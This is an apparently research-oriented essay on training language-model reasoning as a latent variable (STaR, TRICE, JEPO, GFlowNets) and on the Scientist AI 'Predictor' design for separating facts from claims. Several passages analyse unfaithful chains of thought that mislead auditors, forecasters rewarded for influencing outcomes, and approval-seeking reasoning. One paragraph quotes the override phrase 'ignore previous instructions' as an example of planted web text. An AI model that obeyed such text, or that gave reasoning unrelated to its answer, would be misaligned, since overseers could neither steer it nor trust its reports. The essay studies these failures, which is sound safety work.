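### Keeping the chains that reach the right answer

An influential early method came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It repeats four steps:

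1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write a chain and an answer for every training question.
2. Discard the chains that end in a wrong answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, reveal the right answer and ask for a chain that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the surviving chains, with the hints removed, and start again with the new model.

This is an approximate form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring latent variables and refitting the model to them. The filter in step 2 is the inference step. If the model samples 100 answers to the coat question, about 80 use the addition chain, and 8 of those end in $100. About 20 use the division chain, and 18 of those end in $100. Of the 26 answers that pass the filter, 69% use the division chain, which matches the posterior. A model refitted to those 26 would write the division chain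 69% of the time, and its chance of answering $100 would rise from 0.26 to 0.65. Another round would raise the division chain's share to 95%.

STaR differs from exact EM because it always chooses the most probable next token. On the coat question, it would produce the addition chain every time and never use division, so the question would drop out of training unless step 3 brought it back.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. STaR reached 68.8% without the revealed answers and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 10.7%. The final model had trained on 28.7% of the GSM8K questions, because the model generated no successful chain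 for the others.

### Remembering one chain per question

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) presents TRICE, a method designed to keep hard questions from dropping out of the training data. TRICE stores one chain for each question. At every training step the current model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on whichever correct chain is stored. This is a simple form of MCMC, and with enough steps the distribution of stored chains approaches the posterior. For the coat question, a new chain would succeed about once in four attempts, and between successes the stored chain would keep the question in the training data.

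TRICE also learns from new chains that are wrong, through an extra term in the gradient that makes them less likely. This term reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, and the noise shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions.

The experiments adjusted a trainable prompt for PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and left its parameters alone. On GSM8K the results were:

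| Training method | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, most common of 40 answers | Training questions with a correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no chain | 19.4% | – | – |
| Chains written by people | 58.6% | 73.8% | – |
| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% | 80.2% |
| TRICE, starting from the model's own chains | 74.7% | 82.3% | 98.8% |
| TRICE, starting from chains written by people | 77.7% | 86.6% | 98.4% |
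| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | 87.0% | – |

TRICE did better than training on chains written by people, while STaR did worse. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of the training on human-written chains goes toward matching the writers' style. The evidence for TRICE over simpler sampling is weaker. Rejection sampling draws several fresh chains at each step and trains on those that succeed. On GSM8K, it learned more slowly than TRICE but finished slightly ahead. On 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, TRICE scored 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR.

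### Training on a lower bound

Other methods avoid sampling from the posterior by maximising the ELBO, in this case a lower bound on the log-probability of the answer. The simplest version draws chains from the model itself and averages the log-probability that each one gives to the recorded answer:

0.8 × log 0.1 + 0.2 × log 0.9 = −1.86.

The true log-probability is −1.35. The gap of about 0.52 is the KL divergence from the model's own distribution over chains to the posterior, so it is large when the model mostly writes chains that don't lead to the answer.

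*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities from several chains before taking the logarithm. For the coat question, the bound rises to −1.70 with two chains and −1.55 with four, and approaches −1.35 as the number of chains grows. In the paper's experiments with a method called JEPO, the version that averaged over four chains trained better than the one that scored each chain separately.

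The gradient of the bound has two parts. The first treats log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) as a reward and makes high-reward chains more likely. The second is ordinary supervised learning, which makes the recorded answer more likely after the chain the model wrote. Chen, Feng and colleagues had already used both parts in LaTRO (*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, 2024), which also penalizes moving away from the original model. They call LaTRO self-rewarding because the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, but it still needs recorded answers. Across three models with up to 8 billion parameters, they report average gains on GSM8K of 12.5% over the original models and 9.6% over supervised fine-tuning.

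Because the reward is a probability, no program has to decide whether a newly written answer is right, which is useful when the recorded answer is a long formula or a proof. Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that used an automatic checker. The two had similar test accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. On a harder collection, the checker could not verify at least 40% of the answers, and JEPO did somewhat better once a language model helped with the grading.

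On a third collection, of proofs, the model trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to unseen human proofs than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning did. Tang and colleagues did not grade proofs written by the model, so this result doesn't show that the JEPO model can prove more theorems.

### Proposing chains with the answer in view

If a model almost never solves a question, it learns very little from chains it samples from the question alone. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of methods that rely on such sampling. STaR's hints are one remedy. A more systematic remedy is to train a separate proposer that generates chains from both the question and the answer.

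Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, first tried to train the proposer with the ELBO, but the proposer tended to leak the answer into the chain instead of finding reasoning that led there. They switched to the opposite direction of the KL divergence, which trains the proposer on chains that the main model wrote without a hint, weighted by how often each led to a right answer. The proposer then wrote eight responses for each of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. They weighted each response by how plausible its chain was without the hint and how reliably that chain led to a right answer, and trained the final model on a selection of the responses.

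The method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks when applied to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems gave 51.4%. When the proposer didn't see the answer, the average fell to 48.2%, so seeing the answer accounts for the improvement. GRPO scored 41.5%, but with different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two objectives.

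The weights are also only approximate. A chain may contain thousands of tokens, and multiplying a small difference at each one makes the weights vary wildly. If the main model assigns every token a probability 1% lower than the proposer does, a chain of 1,000 tokens should have its weight multiplied by about 0.00004. Zhou and colleagues instead use the average factor per token, which is 0.99. This makes training stable, but the resulting mixture of chains is no longer the posterior.

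*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2023) used a GFlowNet loss to train a language model to sample from the posterior itself. The reward for a chain is the probability that a fixed copy of the language model assigns to the chain and the answer together. For the coat question, the rewards are 0.08 and 0.18, so the trained sampler would write the division chain 69% of the time. The loss is related to trajectory balance but also compares parts of a chain.

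A small test shows how this differs from maximising a reward. Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J for random whole numbers between 0 and 100, and it produced some far more often than others. Training with PPO made it produce valid numbers but left most of the bias in place. Every valid number earned the same reward, so shifting probability from one to another did not increase the expected reward. The GFlowNet loss is lowest when all valid numbers are equally likely, and training with it reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

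Hu and colleagues report that their method beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective, using ten labelled examples. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, they report a 63% improvement over both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Both tasks need much shorter chains of reasoning than competition problems do.

### What separates these methods from reinforcement learning

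Many current reasoning models train by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, with a reward of 1 if a program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a question is then *p*(*y* | *x*), whose logarithm the latent-variable methods maximise. The gradients are closely related:

∇*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*).

For a single question with one right answer, both therefore push the model in the same direction, towards the posterior over chains. Zhou and colleagues show that GRPO also pushes in this direction when its rewards are 0 or 1. The methods differ in how much weight each question gets:

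| Model's accuracy on the question | Log-probability | Reward of 0 or 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 26% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Reinforcement learning therefore gives hard questions less weight. Zhou and colleagues present this as a previously unnoticed bias, but Phan and colleagues had derived the weighting for the 0-or-1 reward in 2023 and used it to explain why STaR stops learning from difficult questions. The table also overstates how much GRPO favors easy questions, because the log-probability gradient shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. GRPO raises the log-odds of a right answer most on questions that the model solves half the time.

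The logarithm matters more when the answer is uncertain. Suppose that rain followed a certain weather pattern on 60 of 100 recorded days, and the model answers "rain" with probability *q*. The average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*,

which is highest when the model always answers "rain". Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the average log-probability is highest at *q* = 0.6. Tang and colleagues prove that the two objectives have the same optimum, but their proof assumes one correct answer per question. A forecaster has to handle questions without one, and there a reward for correctness produces false certainty.

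The experimental evidence is consistent with this. Damani and colleagues found severe overconfidence in models trained on correctness alone. *EpiCaR* (2026), which aims to teach models what they don't know, describes STaR as a method that puts accuracy first and often worsens calibration as a result. In tests by Tang and colleagues on the harder mathematics collection, JEPO raised the probability of the recorded answers, whereas reinforcement learning improved accuracy without raising that probability. This may be partly because many expressions count as the same answer, and reinforcement learning can favour one that differs from the recorded one.

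Maximising the log-probability allows individual chains to be overconfident as long as their average is correct. For example, if the true chance of rain is 60%, a model could write chains that are certain of rain 60% of the time and chains that are certain of dry weather the other 40%. This is harmless if the predictor averages over many chains, but dangerous if a guardrail reads only one. The simplest lower bound prevents this because it scores each chain separately and gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast that is certain but wrong.

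A model can satisfy either objective without producing a variety of explanations. For the coat question, it can write only the division chain, and losing the addition chain does no harm. But two explanations of why a lamp is dark may make the observations equally probable. Exact EM would preserve their relative probabilities, but training could drop one by chance without worsening the objective, and a predictor that needed both would become overconfident about new questions.

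Training preserves the variety of chains if its target depends on a fixed model, as the GFlowNet sampler's does. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like LaTRO's, can also preserve it. If the answer probabilities stay fixed and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best distribution over chains is the original model's posterior, which gives the division chain a probability of 0.69. Halving the weight raises that probability to 0.95. JEPO uses a weight of 0.001, mainly to keep the answer format stable, and a penalty that weak would preserve almost no variety.

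### Where the answer comes from

The checklist for training objectives gives a different result depending on whether *y* stands for a recorded answer, a person's verdict or a future event.

A recorded answer passes the test, like any answer key written before training, even though most of these methods use policy gradients. LaTRO's reward, which the model computes from its own probabilities, also passes because the model can raise it only by giving the recorded answer a higher probability.

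A human rating does not work as *y*, because raters can approve of wrong reasoning. Let *y* be the event that a rater approves, and suppose that many raters make the usual mistake about discounts. If they approve 70% of responses with the addition chain and 40% of those with the division chain, multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 gives 0.56 and 0.08. The posterior probability of the addition chain is then 0.88, so training makes the wrong reasoning more common than it was originally. The calculation is correct, but it favors the chains that best explain approval. Chen and colleagues note that replacing the log-probability in their objective with another reward gives the standard formula for learning from human feedback.

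When training uses live outcomes, the gradient of the lower bound has a safe part and an unsafe part. In the crowdfunding example, backers prefer campaigns with high published odds, and 0.5 is the only forecast that matches the campaign's actual chance of success after publication. Suppose one chain leads the model to publish 0.5 and another leads it to publish 0.83. Publishing 0.83 makes the campaign succeed about 70% of the time, so that chain has an expected log loss of about 0.665, compared with 0.693 for the honest chain that leads to 0.5.

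The supervised part of the gradient treats the result as a fixed label and lowers the forecast from 0.83 towards 0.70. The part that rewards chains works by trial and error, like the methods Treutlein and Hudson warn about, so it reinforces the chain that made the outcome more predictable.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A chain is true if its statements are true, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The objective asks for neither. Compare two ways in which training could improve the model's answer to the coat question:

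- The model learns to write the division chain every time and answers $100 with probability 0.9.
- The model still writes the addition chain 80% of the time, but now answers $100 with probability 0.9 after either chain.

Both give *p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.9, so the log-probability of the answer cannot distinguish them. In the second case, the written arithmetic usually gives $96 but the answer is $100, so a reader who trusted the chain would be misled about where the answer came from.

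The simplest lower bound can be higher for a model whose answer does not depend on the chain. The original model has a bound of −1.86. A model that answered $100 with probability 0.26 after either chain would be no more accurate, but its bound would be −1.35. The bound equals the log-probability if and only if the answer has the same probability after every chain the model might write, so that the chain makes no difference.

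Several teams ran into this problem in practice. Phan and colleagues tried training a proposer that saw the answer. It imitated the main model's reasoning until the end and then pasted in the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning supported it. In one run, the KL divergence between the proposer and the main model was about 0.6 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer, so almost all the effect of seeing the answer appeared in the last few words. The leaked answers that Zhou and colleagues describe are a similar shortcut. Tang and colleagues found that a large weight on the supervised part of JEPO made it overfit when answers were short. They suggest that the model was learning to give the recorded answer even after a poor chain of thought.

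Filtering by the final answer removes only some bad reasoning. In the coat example, 31% of the surviving chains still contain the mistake. Zelikman and colleagues found chains on CommonsenseQA that reached the right option through recognisable fallacies, such as asserting that the question implied the answer. A guess passes the filter one time in five when there are five options, and half the time when there are two. They say that two-option questions yield many poor chains, and they call filtering these out an open problem. This problem is a particular concern for Scientist AI because its Predictor answers true-or-false questions.

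Human judgement of the chains isn't a reliable substitute. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 online workers to rank explanations of correctly answered questions, the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to ones written by people. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of collecting good explanations, and do not conclude that the model reasons as well as a person.

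How much this matters depends on how the predictor is used. A predictor can return accurate probabilities with unfaithful chains, and most of the experiments measured only the answers. Phan and colleagues saw some correct answers with wrong reasons and report that these didn't seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks. But an auditor who reads the chain to decide whether to trust a forecast needs the chain to be both true and faithful.

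### Scoring each step for truth

One reply is to score the steps as well as the answer. Suppose a separate check gives the addition chain a 2% chance of containing only true steps, and the division chain a 98% chance. Multiplying the earlier products by these probabilities gives 0.0016 for the addition chain and 0.1764 for the division chain, which raises the division chain's share from 69% to 99%. The check would also catch the model that writes the wrong arithmetic and then answers $100.

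A program can check arithmetic and formal proofs, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the chain is. Most reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked this way. If people score the steps, the objective again rewards approval, now at each step. If a model scores them, the scores are only as good as its ability to tell whether a statement is true. Scientist AI uses the second approach, since the Predictor can assign its own probability to each statement the Explainer proposes. This is promising because a statement doesn't count as true merely for having made an answer likely, but the quality of the chains then depends on the same probabilities that training is meant to improve.

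Multiplying the scores of individual steps could lead training to remove the reasoning altogether, because a chain of 20 steps that are each 98% likely to be true scores only 0.67, while an empty chain scores 1. Phan and colleagues saw chains shrink to nothing for a different reason, when their weighting method favoured short ones. True steps can also be irrelevant. Some of the fallacies in STaR's output were statements on the topic of the question that gave no reason for the answer.

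Even a chain of true and relevant steps may be unfaithful, because the network could have reached its answer by another route. One can test for this by editing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. In the original coat example, replacing the division chain with the addition chain lowers the probability of $100 from 0.9 to 0.1, so the reasoning affects the answer. In the model that answers $100 after either chain, the same edit doesn't change the answer. The test can reveal a chain that has no effect, but passing it doesn't show that the network uses the words as a reader would understand them.

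### Chains that are no longer in words

Much of the 2026 work on latent reasoning replaces written chains with something shorter to improve efficiency. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in short sequences of new symbols that have no prior meaning. The ideal objective is again the probability of the answer summed over all sequences. Since this sum cannot be computed in practice, training alternates between proposing a sequence and updating the model on it. Written reasoning guides the early proposals, but the finished model works without it.

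*Latent Thought Flow* (2026) replaces the words in a chain of thought with lists of numbers and lets the model vary how many lists it produces before answering. Training doesn't require written reasoning, so the model may have to learn what to compute and when to stop from the quality of the final answer alone.

*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) also uses numerical thoughts, but infers them separately for each training example in 16 small optimisation steps instead of training a network to propose them. This is partly to avoid posterior collapse, a common failure in which a language model learns to ignore its latent variable. The coat model has a similar problem when it answers $100 whichever chain it has written.

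Losing the readable steps may be acceptable in an efficient chatbot, but in a trustworthy predictor it removes the proposed safeguard, because a list of numbers contains no statement that anyone could score as true or false. *ReGuLaR* (2026) preserves more of the link to readable text by training each hidden state to correspond to one segment of a written chain. Part of its loss measures how well the model can reconstruct the words from the states. A developer could in principle decode the states and check the resulting text, but would also have to establish that the text describes what the states contribute to the answer.

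## Can a latent-variable world model separate what is true from what people say?

In the Scientist AI design, the latent variables are statements in natural language. Some are steps in an argument, and others are unobserved facts that might explain what people have said. For example, if a newspaper reports that a town's reservoir contains lead, one latent statement is that the reservoir does contain lead.

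In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a world model generated theories and an inference machine answered questions from them. In the 2026 design, the Predictor supplies every probability, and the Explainer only suggests which latent statements to consider. Generating a false explanation too often is therefore less harmful. In the 2025 design, it made the explanation look too probable, but in the 2026 design it does little damage if the Predictor gives the explanation a low probability. Leaving out an important explanation is as harmful as before.

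### Recording who said what

Before training, a program turns the raw data into contextualized data, in which every record is one of two kinds. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. The claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, for example, becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated it in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. For this reason Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk, called an earlier version of the program a "truthification pipeline". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

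As a precaution, the program records most text, including the claims in scientific papers, as communication acts, meaning things that someone said. Bayesian updating treats every observed statement as certain, so if the program recorded a falsehood as a fact, no later evidence could lower its probability. A false claim attributed to a source remains open to doubt. The boundary between facts and communication acts is less clear in practice than in the definition. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but most datasets would contain it only as something a person wrote.

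The format also handles sentences that may be neither true nor false. It records "Hello!" as the fact that somebody said hello. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but the statement that a particular person said it is still true or false. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that their system would converge on moral truth.

A user can then ask "What would the *Courier* write about the reservoir?", which calls for the kind of answer an ordinary language model gives, or "Does the reservoir contain lead?", which calls for the probability that it does. According to the formal paper, the new format loses no information, because one can recover the probability of a writer's next word by considering every possible continuation that starts with that word. The paper presents this as an engineering requirement and does not test it.

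Attribution may also help against people who tamper with the data. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives them as part of a record of what the page contained, not as an instruction. A thousand planted pages that make the same false claim are evidence only that somebody published them. This protection would fail if an attacker could corrupt the program that writes the records.

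### One training step

The formal paper's requirements suggest a training step roughly like this. Suppose the dataset records that the *Courier* reported lead in the town's reservoir on 3 March 2026.

1. The Explainer proposes latent statements that might explain the record. One of them must be "The town's reservoir contains lead." Others might be "The *Courier* copied the story from a rival" or "The editor wants the mayor to resign."
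2. The Predictor gives each latent statement a probability, and the program draws truth values at random from those probabilities.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely the *Courier* was to publish the report if the latent statements had those truth values.
4. A loss measures how well these probabilities fit the record, the prior and one another, and an update adjusts the Predictor.

Requirement 4.6 in the paper makes the statement about lead compulsory in the first step. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim X, the latent variables must include whether X is true. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, this forces the network to assign a probability to the claim without forcing it to treat the claim as true.

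A small calculation shows how a newspaper report can train a probability that nobody observes. Suppose that lead has a prior probability of 0.1, and that the *Courier* would report it with probability 0.6 if it is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The paper doesn't prescribe a loss, but the evidence lower bound (ELBO) will serve:

| Predictor's probability of lead after the report | ELBO |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.50 |
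| 0.25 | −1.43 |
| 0.50 | −1.57 |
| 1.00 | −2.81 |

The best value is 0.25, the Bayesian posterior, so training raises an estimate of 0.10 and lowers an estimate of 1, even though the dataset contains no test of the water.

This step does not reward influence, because the *Courier* published its report before training began and no answer from the Predictor can change it. The design also treats goals expressed in the text as evidence. The editor's wish for the mayor to resign may explain why the report exists, but the loss does not reward the Predictor for helping the editor.

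### When several sources agree

Suppose that other newspapers are as reliable as the *Courier* and investigate independently. The prior odds of lead are 1 to 9, and each report multiplies them by 0.6/0.2, or 3. After three reports the odds are 27 to 9, so the probability of lead is 0.75. The probability that a fourth newspaper will report lead is then

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50.

| Independent reports so far | Probability of lead | Probability that the next newspaper reports lead |
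|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

With more reports, the probability of lead approaches 1, but the probability of another report never exceeds 0.6, because newspapers often fail to report lead even when it is in their town's water. A model trained to imitate newspapers would learn only the probability of another report (the last column).

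A model could learn that column without estimating the probability of lead. It could give the first report a probability of 0.24, the second 0.30 and the third 0.40. The product is 0.0288, the same probability that the latent-variable model gives to all three reports together. The design makes "X is true" compulsory because a model can fit what people say without estimating whether they are right. The rule also answers the objection that verified facts are rare outside mathematics and the formal sciences, which would leave the Predictor with little practice in judging truth. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under the rule, every recorded claim provides some practice.

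The calculation changes if the newspapers are not independent. If the second and third copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the probability of lead is 0.25. Dates and venues in the records can help the Predictor detect copying.

The Predictor's input often won't show whether the newspapers copied one another. Suppose the Predictor starts with even odds that the other two newspapers repeat whatever the first one prints. Three matching reports have a probability of 0.24 if they copy and 0.0288 if they don't, so the probability of copying rises to 0.89, and the probability of lead comes to 0.30. A Predictor that never considered copying would put the probability of lead at 0.75. The compulsory latent variable doesn't prevent this error, because the rule guarantees that the Explainer will propose "The reservoir contains lead" but not "The newspapers copied one another," which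 the Explainer has to learn to propose.

Newspapers that printed nothing are also evidence. If ten independent newspapers looked into the story and only three reported lead, each of the seven that didn't halves the odds, and the probability of lead falls to about 0.02. A collection of published articles contains no record of those seven. The formal paper therefore includes variables that record which statements entered the dataset, so that a Bayesian reasoner can account for the selection. A network trained on web pages would have to learn about the selection from whatever evidence the pages contain of how people chose what to publish.

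### Swapping "true" and "false"

So far the example has assumed that the latent variable "The reservoir contains lead" means what it says. The newspaper reports alone cannot establish this. Consider a model that has learned the labels the wrong way round:

| | Intended labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "lead" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a report if "lead" is true | 0.6 | 0.2 |
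| Chance of a report if "lead" is false | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of three reports | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |
| Probability of "lead" after three reports | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a fourth report | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two models give the same probability to every possible set of reports, so adding more newspapers cannot help distinguish them. Statisticians call this problem label switching. Designers could prevent it in a toy model by fixing the prior and the newspapers' reliability by hand, but a network trained on a large part of recorded human knowledge has to learn both.

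A subtler and more worrying error is that the latent variable could come to mean "People in the town are worried about lead." If worry has a prior probability of 0.1 and newspapers report lead with probability 0.6 when people are worried and 0.2 when they aren't, this reading also fits the reports perfectly. Developers would soon notice a model that labeled every well-known fact false, but they might miss one that reported public opinion, because public opinion is right about most things they can easily check.

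### What could fix the meaning

Bengio and colleagues expect a latent statement to get its meaning from all the evidence it helps to explain, including measurements, deductions, paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions, and claims by many authors in different places and periods. These kinds of evidence rule out different errors.

Entailment can reveal that a model has swapped the labels "true" and "false", but contradiction alone can't, because a statement and its negation still have opposite truth values after the swap. Suppose two independent claims, A and B, each have a probability of 0.75, so the probability that both are true is 0.56. A model with swapped labels would give each claim 0.25 and their conjunction 0.44. But "A and B" entails A, so it can't be more probable than A. A loss that penalises inconsistency would count this as an error even without any verified facts.

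Logic is less effective against the public-opinion reading, since a town's false beliefs can be consistent with each other. Measurements are more useful, and they also expose swapped labels quickly. Suppose that laboratories tested 20 reservoirs and found lead in ten, and that one newspaper covered each town. If the newspapers reported lead in six of the ten towns that had it and two of the ten that didn't, these records are 1,296 times as probable under the intended labels as under the swapped ones. The tests also show that "contains lead" doesn't mean "worries people" if residents of some towns worried about water that was clean, or didn't worry about water that contained lead.

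The problem remains for reservoirs that nobody has tested. A network could learn that "contains lead" refers to the test result where there is one and to public opinion everywhere else. Both this reading and the intended one would fit all the records.

The paper relies on compression to separate what is true from what people say. The same words name the latent fact and the content of the newspapers' claims, so the shortest description of the data gives those words a single meaning. A meaning that changes between tested and untested reservoirs needs an extra rule. If the prior probability halves with each additional bit, a 20-bit rule makes that interpretation about a million times less probable before the model sees any data. Facts can also explain more than opinions can. An English-language and a French-language newspaper may have readers with different worries, but both report on the same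 water, so one fact can replace two separate opinions in explaining their reports.

I find no obvious flaw in the direction of this argument, but its strength is uncertain.

The Predictor needs a good model of public opinion anyway, to explain why newspapers print what they do, so a rule that relies on that model may be short. It is also unclear how closely a trained network would follow a prior based on description length.

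The paper presents all this as an assumption. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable explanations will typically give latent facts a central role. Assumption 4.11 is that a Predictor with enough contextualized data and computing power will cover the intended meaning of the statements that matter. Bengio and colleagues call both assumptions modelling and engineering premises, support them with informal arguments, and say developers should test them wherever possible. When asked at the conference which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He said he had arguments that the meaning of latent variables wouldn't drift, but couldn't completely rule out that it would.

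He suggested checking whether the latent variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This check would catch swapped labels, but it might miss variables that represent public opinion instead of truth, because an ordinary language model also learned from what people write.

When the evidence doesn't settle the meaning, the Predictor should fall back on treating the ambiguity as a reason for uncertainty. If it gave the intended and swapped labels equal weight after three reports, it would answer 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. A guardrail that received this answer about a possible harm would probably block the action. The fallback works only if the network gives weight to both readings, because a network that had settled on the wrong one would give a wrong answer with high confidence.

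### How much latent knowledge the design would elicit

Scientist AI's latent variables have names in ordinary language, and a user can ask about them directly. In the usual version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the model's variables are unnamed, so nobody knows where to look for its beliefs.

In the earlier example, 80% of the programs are faulty, but engineers approve 90% of all programs. If the engineers can't see the faults, their approval is no evidence that a program works. The Predictor could then give "An engineer would approve this program" a probability of 0.9 and "This program is correct" a probability of 0.2. It could learn the difference from approved programs that failed when run, since the output of a computation counts as a factual observation. If no such failures were recorded, the data would not distinguish "correct" from "approved", and the impossibility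 result of Friedl and colleagues would still be an obstacle.

The Explainer offers some further protection. When the Predictor averages over latent statements, it uses their probabilities to calculate the answer, as the forecast of a fourth report used the probability of lead. This makes the written reasoning harder to separate from the answer than an ordinary chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues add that an argument whose steps don't support its conclusion would create inconsistent probabilities, which the loss penalises. They acknowledge that beliefs no statement can express could still affect the network's outputs, and describe the problem as only partially mitigated.

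Bengio made the stronger claim to 80,000 Hours that questions in natural language will get honest answers even if the network contains hidden beliefs that are not in natural language. This follows only if the latent statements have their intended meanings and the trained network closely approximates the posterior.

In his talk, Bengio argued that a guardrail doesn't need a complete solution. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that returns "true" or "false" when its probability is close enough to 1 or 0, and "unknown" otherwise. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the "true" and "false" outputs become trustworthy. The classifier may still return "unknown" for a statement it could have resolved, but a guardrail can block the action when that happens. His argument leaves open how much data and computing power are enough.

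It also applies only to statements that follow from the data with certainty, which excludes most questions about future harm. Bengio covers those by rephrasing them as statements about posterior probability. Three newspaper reports don't prove that the reservoir contains lead, but the statement "The posterior probability of lead is between 0.7 and 0.8" follows mathematically from the prior and the records. If developers know that the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, any answer between 0.72 and 0.78 establishes that statement.

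Rephrasing makes the question precise but doesn't determine what "lead" represents in the network. With the swapped labels, the statement "The posterior probability of lead is between 0.2 and 0.3" would follow just as rigorously from the same records.

### What the evidence covers

The formal paper reports no experiments and lists testing contextualization empirically as an open problem. As an early implementation, it cites 2022 work by Deleu, Góis and colleagues, who used a GFlowNet to sample causal diagrams. They inferred the diagrams from tables of measurements, so their work involved no communication acts and no latent statements whose meaning could drift. Other experiments have trained networks to approximate small posteriors, or trained language models to treat reasoning as a latent variable. None of these experiments tests the full design, which combines contextualized data, compulsory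 latent facts and a Bayesian objective.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of whether a Predictor understands factual statements as intended:

- Ask about the same claim as a fact and as something that a person said, and see whether the answers differ where they should.
- Paraphrase or translate a statement, and see whether its probability stays the same.
- Check that the probabilities respect contradictions and entailments.
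- Ask factual questions about subjects on which the training data contained almost nothing but communication acts.

The last test would be most informative where most sources are wrong and the developers know it. For example, they could leave out of the training data some laboratory results from towns where newspapers had mostly been wrong about lead. A Predictor that had learned to report public opinion would repeat the newspapers' mistake, while one that had learned the intended meaning should do better if the remaining evidence, such as the age of the pipes, supported the correct answer.

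The choice of verified facts also matters for such experiments. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested building a rough first version by having language models label who said what and compile a list of facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that the plan was to start with an early, imperfect version. But facts that nearly everyone accepts help little in distinguishing "true" from "widely believed", because they are both. The formal paper's narrower category of measurements, computations and proofs would be more useful, especially where it includes results that surprised people.

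### Fine-tuning an existing model or starting again

LawZero plans to try two approaches. One is to continue training a capable existing model with contextualized data and the new objective. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show that measured honesty improves during this fine-tuning, with no loss of capability. The other is to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch.

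The paper's guarantees apply only to the second route. Requirement 3.25 allows the Predictor to train only on contextualized data, but a pretrained language model has already learned from ordinary text. In that text, "The reservoir contains lead" appears without a label, whether it comes from a chemist, a novelist or a liar. The model has therefore learned to treat the bare sentence as something people write. Scientist AI uses the same kind of sentence for facts, so fine-tuning would have to replace the meaning the model has already learned, and that meaning might survive on subjects the new data rarely cover.

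The safety argument provides a separate reason to train from scratch. It relies on the claim that dangerous Predictors are very rare among randomly initialised networks, and on the assumption that training doesn't make them much more common. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people who pursue goals, so the rarity of dangerous Predictors among random networks is weak evidence that a pretrained model is safe.

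Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning could still help to show whether the new objective improves safety and reasoning compared with ordinary training. But either result would be ambiguous. If a fine-tuned model gave better-calibrated answers, it might have learned to separate facts from claims, or it might have learned a new way of presenting its existing estimates of what people believe. If it didn't improve, what it learned in pretraining might be the cause. Small models trained from scratch avoid this ambiguity, but they may handle language too poorly to test the assumptions about meaning.

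### The cost of building it

Bengio doesn't expect training to cost much more than it does for current models, because the design can use the same network architectures, optimisation methods and raw text. Only the format of the data and the objective change. This estimate is hard to check without a finished algorithm. Preparing the data means converting a very large body of text into attributed statements, and the Explainer adds computation to each training step. If it proposed four sets of five latent statements for a record, the Predictor would have to estimate 20 probabilities for the latent statements and four for the record, whereas predicting the record directly requires only one. Processing related statements together could reduce the extra computation.

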